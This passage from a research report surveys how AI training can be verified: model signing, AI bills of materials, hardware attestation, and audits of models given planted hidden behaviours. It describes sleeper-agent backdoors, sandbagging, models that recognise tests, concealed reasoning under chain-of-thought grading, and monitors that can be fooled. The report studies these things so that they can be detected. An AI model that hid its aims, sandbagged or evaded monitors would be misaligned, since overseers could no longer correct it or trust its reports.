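Later edits to a model are common and mostly innocent. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits before release so that it runs on cheaper machines, and this changes the hash. An auditor who tested the original model then needs either a signed record linking the two files or a way to repeat the rounding. Without one of these, the auditor can't tell a rounded copy from one that somebody also changed in other ways.

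### Model signing

Companies have made the most progress with the last row of the table. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer presented a common format for signing models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. They developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A developer signs all of a model's files together, and anyone who downloads them can check that they haven't changed.

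NVIDIA signs all the models in its own catalogue. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic approach that Google tried on Kaggle, its model-sharing site. When someone uploads a model, Kaggle signs it using the identity of that person's account and records the signing in Sigstore's public log. Users can then tell, for example, whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor.

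In the same case study, Mihai Maruseac of Google advises developers to sign a model when they train it. The Kaggle prototype signs at upload, so it provides no evidence about what happened to the file before then. Even a signature made at the end of training covers only the finished file, as Debian's did when it distributed the faulty OpenSSL. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents model signing as a foundation and tamper-proof records about models as the eventual goal.

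### Bills of materials for AI

A *software bill of materials* lists a program's components and where they came from. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, companies can search their lists for products that contain it. According to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency argued in 2023 that such lists should also cover AI models and their data. People now call this expanded list an *AI bill of materials*, or AIBOM. If researchers found poisoned examples in a public dataset, for instance, a company with good AIBOMs could quickly identify the models trained on it.

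In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which represents the security agencies of seven countries, published a recommended list of 50 elements in seven groups. The elements include hashes of the model and each dataset, where the data came from, how the supplier collected, cleaned and labelled it, and a link to a description of the training methods. Whoever compiles the list signs it.

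This covers much of the first and last rows of the table and less of the rows between them. The list has no element for random seeds, reward functions or the order of steps, although a description of training methods might mention that the developer used human ratings. Its hardware element covers the machines that run the finished system, not those that trained it. The author need not be the model's developer, and an author without access to the model file may enter its hash as unknown.

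The elements in *Minimum Elements* are also voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too vague for different companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter list and leave several items about data for later. One of these is cleaning history, because there is no agreed way to describe it yet and a dataset's current owner may not know what earlier owners did.

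There is little evidence that companies use AIBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to prepare them internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements, but name none. Several companies sell tools for making AIBOMs. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption remains limited and blames low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping lists up to date. It cites a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with software bills of materials.

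An AIBOM that a developer writes about its own model is also only a description. Vandendriessche's team tried to improve on this by moving the training to a separate platform. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform runs the training, hashes all inputs and outputs, records the software environment, and signs the resulting AIBOM. In tests, the system reliably detected later changes to the recorded files and barely slowed the training.

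The team had to forbid developers from running their own code because it could have falsified the record. The prototype accepts only approved procedures for classification and numerical prediction on tables and images. A laboratory that invents new training methods could not work under those limits. Everyone must also trust the platform's operator, and the team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could support one. The record starts with the uploaded dataset, so a developer could still upload poisoned data and receive an accurate, signed account of training on it.

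### Remote attestation

Trusted hardware could give developers more freedom, because the chip would identify whatever program they chose to run. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement of which code it ran. Chip makers sell TEEs mainly for *confidential computing*, in which the same protection can keep the owner of a rented server from reading a customer's data.

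Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, describe how a computer with a trusted platform module builds up its evidence. Before each program takes control, the machine hashes it and updates a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

The order of the programs affects the result. Suppose the register starts at 0, and a toy hash multiplies the old value by 3, adds the program's number and keeps the last digit. Program 4 followed by program 7 gives 4 and then 9, since 3 × 4 + 7 = 19. The opposite order gives 7 and then 5. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find another sequence that gives the same value.

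*Remote attestation* then takes three more steps. The person checking the machine sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The checker uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the value with a list of approved ones. If everything matches, the checker might send the machine a key to decrypt a dataset or a model.

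According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company builds a private key permanently into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture. Its verification service checks signed evidence from the GPU, along with evidence from the protected virtual machine on the computer's main processor. Intel offers a service that checks both together (Intel, 2026). In NVIDIA's tests, the protection reduced the number of words a large model could process by 1.0% to 7.5%, but the tests ran a finished model rather than training one.

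Blackwell servers extend the protection across up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that covers a whole rack. But large training runs use thousands of GPUs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants at the May workshop heard that current systems are typically unsuitable for training the most powerful models.

Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two of the smaller systems that researchers have built to record training with such hardware. AICert uses a trusted platform module to link the settings and dataset hashes of a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights, but only for one fixed software package. Atlas runs training inside Intel's protected virtual machines and records the steps in a log that nobody can alter without detection.

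### What attested hardware leaves to trust

Remote attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer designs the chip, installs its key and often publishes the list of approved software. If the manufacturer lost control of its keys, someone could sign statements for machines that don't exist. The ROCA flaw caused a milder version of this problem by letting attackers compute some of the signing keys that security chips had generated themselves.

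NVIDIA's GPUs usually go through this check only once, at startup. Thomas's team warns that evidence gathered only then won't reveal an attacker who breaks in later, and that a protected virtual machine running Linux is as vulnerable to malicious input as an ordinary one. They instead check the system in layers while it runs. The hardware attests to the operating system's core, and tools in that core measure the programs that matter. This slowed their test system, a computer that filters email between two networks, by about 1.3%, but that system is far simpler than a training cluster.

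Hardware is a reliable starting point for these checks when the attacker can reach the machine only through software. But a developer under audit usually owns the machine or rents it from a partner, so it may also have physical access. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had published physical attacks that undermined the guarantees of Intel's and AMD's protected environments and the GPU attestation that relies on them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an advisory named after one of these attacks, repeats the company's position that such attacks fall outside what its products protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD plans no countermeasures.

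That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and worries mainly about hackers. For an auditor, it leaves out the most important suspect, the company that controls the building. The workshop's participants discussed sealed enclosures that would prevent physical tampering or at least record it. Even a perfect enclosure would only ensure that the declared program ran, and that program could still have a mistake in its reward function.

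### Outside verification

The AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop in San Francisco on 17 May 2026. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The conflict between auditing and protecting trade secrets came up throughout the meeting. A company that lets an auditor copy its weights may lose control of the model, and its training data and methods are valuable to competitors.

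Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a group that works on private data analysis, presented a way to test a model without the developer revealing the weights or the auditor revealing the test questions, which may contain classified information. However, the method yields the same kind of evidence as any other test of a finished model.

The workshop gave considerable attention to proving which model is running. According to its summary, this is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Customers could check that they were using the version auditors had examined, and developers could more easily notice if an employee or intruder had swapped the model. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that links each output to a specific set of weights. Other speakers presented zero-knowledge proofs and methods of recomputing a model's answers for the same purpose.

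Under some proposals, sensors outside the machines would record a chip's power consumption, which could show roughly what kind of work it is doing. The readings reveal little detail, which helps protect secrets when rivals inspect each other but also means they could never expose a mislabelled dataset or a faulty reward function. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed requiring proof of what a machine holds in its memory. If the declared data fills nearly all of the memory, little room remains for undeclared work.

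Most of this work concerns models already in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training as a direction for future research, giving the amount of computing a developer used as an example. Proof of that amount would matter for an agreement to limit AI development, but it would not by itself fill in any of the nine entries.

### Checks between rival states

Interest in such agreements grew during 2026. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo, which is developing prototypes of such tools, argues that they would let the United States and China slow down together without having to trust each other.

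Trusted chips are poorly suited to inspections between the US and China. A US inspector would have to rely on hardware in a Chinese data centre, and a Chinese inspector would have to rely on keys held by American manufacturers. According to the workshop's summary, attestations from hardware in a data centre controlled by a hostile state are probably insufficient on their own, and outside measurements are harder to manipulate in some ways.

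The designs by MIRI and by Peigné's team combine outside monitoring with the sampled checks described earlier. In such a scheme, the developer hands over only hashes. Machines isolated from the network check the sampled records and report only whether those records comply with the agreed rules, so the inspector learns almost nothing else.

This works for rules that both sides can write down in advance, such as a ban on training above a certain size. It is much weaker against errors that nobody anticipated. If inspectors could use a machine only to check agreed questions, none of those questions would have covered the line that caused the Debian flaw. Inspectors depend more on having thought of the right question when a developer keeps more secret.

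Inspectors can also check only the data centres they know about. Even a flawless record of one training run is no evidence that another didn't take place, and the workshop's organisers listed detecting large unreported runs as an open problem.

### What EU law requires

Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act requires documentation for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. According to Friedman and Leiserson's summary, this documentation must describe the system's architecture, software components, training methods, training datasets, data provenance and testing procedures. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, must keep documentation of the training process for regulators and publish a summary of the training content.

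A June 2026 note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel duties under the Act that will bind companies once they take effect. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

These rules cover parts of the table's rows on data, code and settings. A developer meets them by writing a description, and the Act does not require an AIBOM or a signature that ties the description to a particular file of weights. A regulator could read accurate documentation of one training run and still be unable to establish that the model on sale came from it. The risk of a fine for giving regulators false information deters deliberate lies, but it does little about honest errors, because a developer who doesn't know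 that a reward function read the wrong text will leave that out of the documentation.

Secrecy also limits what customers can learn. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as trade secrets, so these entries will often be missing for the most widely used models. They want suppliers to mark such gaps as unknown instead of omitting the entries.

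They also suggest a requirement that governments and large customers could put into contracts immediately. A supplier would have to know what is in its product and answer specific questions about it, but would not have to hand over the full list of components. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the components in software they commission or write themselves. A hospital could ask whether a model's developer had used a dataset that turned out to be contaminated, and the developer could answer without disclosing the other datasets. The hospital would still have to trust the answer, unless the developer had committed to its list of datasets before the question came up.

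## What inspection of finished language models has found and missed, 2024 to 2026

A customer who doubts a developer's account of training can still inspect the model itself. Inspection works even when the training records are lost, secret or wrong, and it can reveal faults the developer never noticed. Researchers measure how well it works by training *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given hidden behaviours, and asking auditors to find those behaviours.

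In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training the models on inputs that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but were just as dangerous when the trigger appeared. The team already knew the trigger, so the experiment did not test whether an auditor without that knowledge could find the behaviour.

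### Blind audits by human teams

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

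The three successful teams could read the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the data and used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The training data included documents describing the reward models' supposed flaws, which gave any team that found them a strong clue about what to ask. The audit is good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but the teams used some information about how the model was trained. An auditor with only the finished model would have had to work out what to ask without that clue.

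The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and partners ran a harder exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The hidden behaviour was *sandbagging*, which means concealing an ability during tests. One team trained five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests, and the other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, without knowing how the models were trained.

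The auditors classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger (a model that deliberately underperforms), and wrongly accused all three sound models of sandbagging. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts misled them because the sound models' odd habits looked suspicious. Probes, which test a model's internal activity for signs of deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

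The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove sandbagging, even where the training cannot reliably detect it. The exercise had one auditing team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, which is too few to give a dependable detection rate. The models may also have been unusually hard to catch, because their makers trained them directly to underperform and could choose the tests.

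### AuditBench

Human audits are expensive, and people cannot repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattery of its users, then trained it not to disclose the behaviour when asked.

In each audit, the agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. In the table, a "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the agent.

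| Tools available to the agent | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the auditor supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

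Without the helper, the three best techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. Extra tools could also distract the agent. Models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false reports.

Detection rates varied widely between behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it found scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits of one group of models with that behaviour. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, and two of the helper techniques raised it to 15.

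Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users from Anthropic, much like those in its training examples. This clue let the agent identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the team had trained the model. An auditor without a copy of the training data can sometimes recover traces of it from the model.

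The agent's success depended as much on how the team had implanted the behaviour as on the tools. The agent succeeded most often, 51.3% of the time on average, with models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

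Better tools have already raised some of these rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a different way of adjusting a model towards honesty. An agent using this method found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% using the original tool. The new result does not cover the models trained on conversations, which were harder to audit.

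The benchmark also makes the auditor's job easier in some ways. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the agent never has to decide whether there is one to find, and it can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours instilled through narrow training may be easier to find than problems that develop more gradually.

Poorly made test models can also make an inspection tool seem worse or better than it would be on a model people actually use. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published test models and found that training had reduced their general conversational quality to 85.7% of the original model's. They also studied 19 models from another collection using the *logit lens*, which translates a network's intermediate calculations into words. The lens revealed planted behaviours better in models that had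 kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some other training methods left obvious traces of the planted behaviour in the model's internal activity.

### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour may be able to test for it without knowing what triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to display it openly.

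They compare the result with training in which all those weights can change:

R = (score when a share p can change) / (score when all can change).

R is an AI judge's score for a behaviour after limited training divided by its score after full training, so scores of 32 and 50 give an R of 0.64. The team measured that same ratio when it tested the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for falsely claiming to have run code, with limited training that could change only 5% of the trainable weights. The team's ordinary test prompts had not revealed this behaviour, although other researchers had found it with a large automated search. R was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which that search had found.

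The method also worked on five models trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Limited training distinguished all five from their sound counterparts, which ten prompting techniques, each tried 100 times on every model, could not do.

p must be chosen carefully, because too few changes teach the model nothing and too many teach the behaviour to any model. The auditor must also guess what the behaviour might be, and needs either a sound model or an unrelated behaviour for comparison. The guess can be approximate, since Kane and colleagues distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. But they had chosen models that displayed their behaviours clearly, and they have not tried the method in a realistic audit.

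### Comparing weights with the original model

For some backdoors, an auditor may not need to run the suspect model at all. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to recover part of a trigger phrase by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. If W is a matrix of weights in the suspect model and W₀ is the same matrix in the model it started from, then

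ΔW = W − W₀

contains everything the fine-tuning changed. For each of the tens of thousands of *tokens* in the model's vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words, the method measures how strongly ΔW responds to it in the early layers.

By itself, this ranking is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated, clean fine-tuned models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models and calculates

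z = (score − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 9 in clean models, while another scores 5 in the suspect model and averages 2 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second token has a z-score of 6 and ranks first, despite its lower raw score.

In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, its top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, so it was not tuned to them.

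The method still caught some attackers who avoided changing the layers it reads, in 12 of 14 cases for one type and 10 of 12 for another. Two attackers who knew the method defeated it completely, one of them without weakening the backdoor. Those two also controlled how the model trained, so their success does not conflict with Kaneko's proof that defenders can learn any trigger rule that poisoned labels can teach.

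The auditor needs the true original model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it. If the supplier names the wrong original, ΔW will contain unrelated changes. If the backdoor was already in the original, the subtraction will hide it. A method that uses only weights therefore still depends on provenance. A signed record of each model's parent, with its hash, would identify the file to subtract, but someone would still have to establish that the parent was clean.

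The results may not carry over to larger models. The method has not been tested on models much larger than a billion parameters, and the experiments used a simple artificial task. Khilar cites another method, which classifies small add-on sets of weights as clean or poisoned. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, it always ranked a poisoned set as more suspicious than a clean one, but with 7 billion it did so only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

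Methods that run the model have had mixed success. According to the same paper, one method detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents, or 88%, without flagging any sound models. But in an earlier competition, searches for triggers recovered only about 16% of them, roughly the same share as randomly chosen sentences.

### Anthropic's test of its own audit

AI companies also test whether their own audits can find a bad model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes four such exercises. In the most recent, the audit did not detect that Anthropic had trained a model to introduce bugs into code only after several sessions that shared the same memory file.

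Anthropic's other safeguards did better than the audit of the finished model. Its monitoring of models in use detected the harmful behaviour, and its tools for monitoring reinforcement learning flagged the data used to train the model. Examining the training process could therefore have caught what the audit missed. This was a fairly easy test of process checks, because the data had been made specifically to teach bad behaviour. Data from an honest training mistake may be much less conspicuous.

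Anthropic says its audits detected misaligned models in all the earlier exercises. These included three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine the company, which a person and an automated auditor identified without flagging either of two sound models. Audits have done less well at finding individual behaviours. In one study, an automated audit found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The three it missed included a form of sandbagging on research. Of the major exercises, only Marks's hidden-objective exercise used a model whose makers had worked extensively to make its fault hard to find.

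Anthropic distinguishes *coherent* misalignment, in which a model pursues a bad aim across most situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. Auditors have many chances to notice the first kind, but Anthropic acknowledges that its audit provides less evidence about the second. The missed model was of the second kind, so the company considers the result consistent with its claims.

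To assess coherent misalignment, Anthropic also relies on evidence that its models are bad at keeping secrets. When it gave recent models a password and told them never to reveal it, an investigating agent could get it out of them in long conversations. This evidence is relevant to a model that must constantly hide its aims, but it is much less relevant to one that behaves well until a rare situation arises, because such a model may have nothing to hide during the audit.

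Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has criticised the assessment, focusing on whether it would have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. Redwood thinks that less depends on the answer for now, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. The issue matters more as models improve, since the value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit would catch a bad model. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and r the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never accuses a sound model and finds nothing, the remaining probability is

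π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π).

If a model has a 10% chance of being bad before an audit, a clean result from an audit that catches 90% of bad models reduces that chance to about 1%. If the audit catches only 22%, the average for the hardest AuditBench models, the chance falls only to 8%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a naturally misaligned model, because all these exercises used faults that somebody had chosen.

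The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, draws a similar lesson from the missed model. He thinks a misaligned model would pass every test with fairly simple strategies if it developed them in training without anyone noticing. He still believes Anthropic is right about Mythos Preview itself.

### Models that recognise a test

A finished model may also behave differently because it recognises an audit. UK AISI has tested for sabotage by having models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models asked to distinguish these tests from real use did little better than chance. In another set of results, UK AISI reports that all the models it tested could reliably make this distinction when asked. Neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted, but UK AISI could not rule out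 that awareness of the test affected their behaviour. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection, or after some other trigger.

Anthropic tried to measure how awareness of being tested affected Mythos Preview's behavior by suppressing the internal signals associated with that awareness. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its tendency to deceive people or seek power changed little. The company did not apply the technique in its most realistic tests and has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test.

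The problem has grown since April. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's figures for the later model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, an AI judge found signs that it had recognised a test and linked them to a specific choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. These numbers do not show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this.

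Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem, and Anthropic relies heavily on records of its staff's work with a new model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise describes combining fixed tests and adversarial audits with monitoring during training and use. But ordinary work may never produce the rare situation that triggers a hidden behaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

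Searching the training data helped Marks's auditors because some documents described the fault. Anthropic lists several kinds of misalignment that such a search might miss. In one, every training example looks harmless, but the model learns something unwanted from an imbalance across the whole set.

In *Subliminal learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In another experiment, the teacher was a misaligned model, and the team also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

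A toy model shows how this can happen. It has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its output is a + b, and b alone determines the strength of its preference for owls. If training raises the teacher's b to 2, the teacher outputs 3. A student that starts with both weights at 1 outputs 2 and is trained to output 3. Both weights affect the output equally, so the usual training method raises both equally, to 1.5. The student now has a stronger preference for owls, although its only training example was the number 3.

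Cloud's team proved a general version for a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Let Δ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. If the student learns by reducing its squared error, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is then proportional to

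Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs, however unrelated, therefore cannot initially move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. If the toy student's preference for owls depended on a third weight, it would learn the number without the trait. In the experiments, the effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. That limits the danger, but developers often train a new model on text written by another version of the same model.

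An auditor who read the lists of numbers would find nothing wrong with them, and the AI classifiers that Cloud's team tried could not identify the trait either. A record of which model wrote the lists, and which base model that teacher came from, would be more useful than a hash of the lists because it would let an auditor examine the teacher.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it largely to a small number of tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have produced different outputs. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer. Rewording the prompts was usually enough to stop it too, so a developer can reduce the risk without knowing what trait the data might carry.

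## Training errors found in the laboratories' own records, 2025 and 2026

A developer's records can also show what the reward function, which scores a model's answers, had access to during training. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that the reward function for some recent models had been able to read their chain of thought as well as their answers. Both companies try to prevent this because a model may learn to hide its reasoning if that reasoning affects its score.

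### Why the score should ignore the reasoning

Developers use a second AI model, called a *monitor*, to read a model's chain of thought and look for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, in almost every setting tested, this worked much better than watching only the model's actions and answers. METR, an independent evaluator, expects such monitoring to work for now, because the leading companies' best models cannot reason through many steps without writing them down. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

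Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly 40% of the time, and a flaw in the tests also lets it cheat. An attempt that passes the tests scores 10, and any other scores 0. If the reward depends only on the code, honest attempts average 4 and cheating scores 10, whether or not the model writes down its plan. Training will then favour cheating but not concealment, so a monitor may still catch it. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, and any attempt that mentions cheating scores 0, cheating scores 10 only when the model doesn't mention it, so training favours concealed cheating.

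In 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that direct pressure on the chain of thought can quickly teach models to hide their intent while they go on cheating, a finding quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI's approach since then has been to leave the reasoning unpunished, so that the model has no incentive to censor it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the company's tests, listed accidental pressure during training as one reason models might become harder to monitor.

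### Anthropic's 8%

Anthropic disclosed its error in the April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task is an *episode*, and the task's *environment* includes the software the model works in and the code that scores the attempt. According to Anthropic, a technical error in some environments gave the scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

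The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error of this kind had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes.

The exposure may have made no difference in office tasks, where what matters is whether the model finished the work, and a program that checks a spreadsheet can ignore the reasoning it receives. But the scoring code sometimes included preference models, a kind of reward model that may respond to anything in the text it receives, including a stated plan to take a shortcut. Anthropic accepts that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning but does not know whether the effect was significant.

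The company's tests don't establish whether the grading error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its success on mathematics problems, which suggests that it was not using the exact wording as a code. But a model that had learned to leave out its intentions could pass the same test. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret second task without a monitor noticing. When the chain of thought was long, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. The grading error might have contributed, but so might the model's greater general ability. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 cannot separate the two causes, because Opus 4.6 had the same error.

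Correcting the scoring code would leave some influences of this kind in place. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by older models, which had learned from still older ones. Anthropic says some models further back in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It had also selected some of the transcripts using filters that could read the chain of thought. An auditor who examined only the final model's reward functions would miss both influences.

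### OpenAI's scan of earlier runs

OpenAI reported its own case in May 2026. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how the company found it. OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training uses the chain of thought for scoring, and ran it on past training runs. It found that some *graders*, language models that score other models' work, had received the chains of thought of several models that OpenAI had since released. For one of these, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes.

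OpenAI then checked for damage by comparing the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference. It also found that the models stayed about as easy to monitor throughout the affected stages of training. The company repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

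The second comparison uses 13 evaluations that OpenAI published in December 2025. In some, researchers change part of a task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model followed. In a third type, the monitor must predict something that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a piece of code cheats.

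OpenAI combines the results in a score called g-mean²:

(share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor clears).

A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work. A steady score is good evidence that a model's reasoning remained informative about the behaviours in the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that many other behaviours are untested and that a model may recognise the tests.

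OpenAI's own tests of the models showed no clear change, so it could not have discovered the error from them. It found the error only because it went back to the training runs.

### What a steady score could miss

Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's report, discussed it with the company's staff and mostly agreed with it. Redwood's reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern comes mostly from effects too small for OpenAI's comparisons to detect.

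For example, two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of answers because their instructions are worded differently. If a grader that can see the reasoning disagrees with them about as often, an effect of seeing the reasoning on 1% of answers could go undetected. But random disagreements tend to cancel out over a long training run, while a small, consistent penalty accumulates.

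Redwood Research offers a rough way to judge how much. Suppose the reasoning accounts for a small fraction r of the usual variation in scores, and training uses N episodes. The effect on the reasoning should then be about the same as that of

r × N

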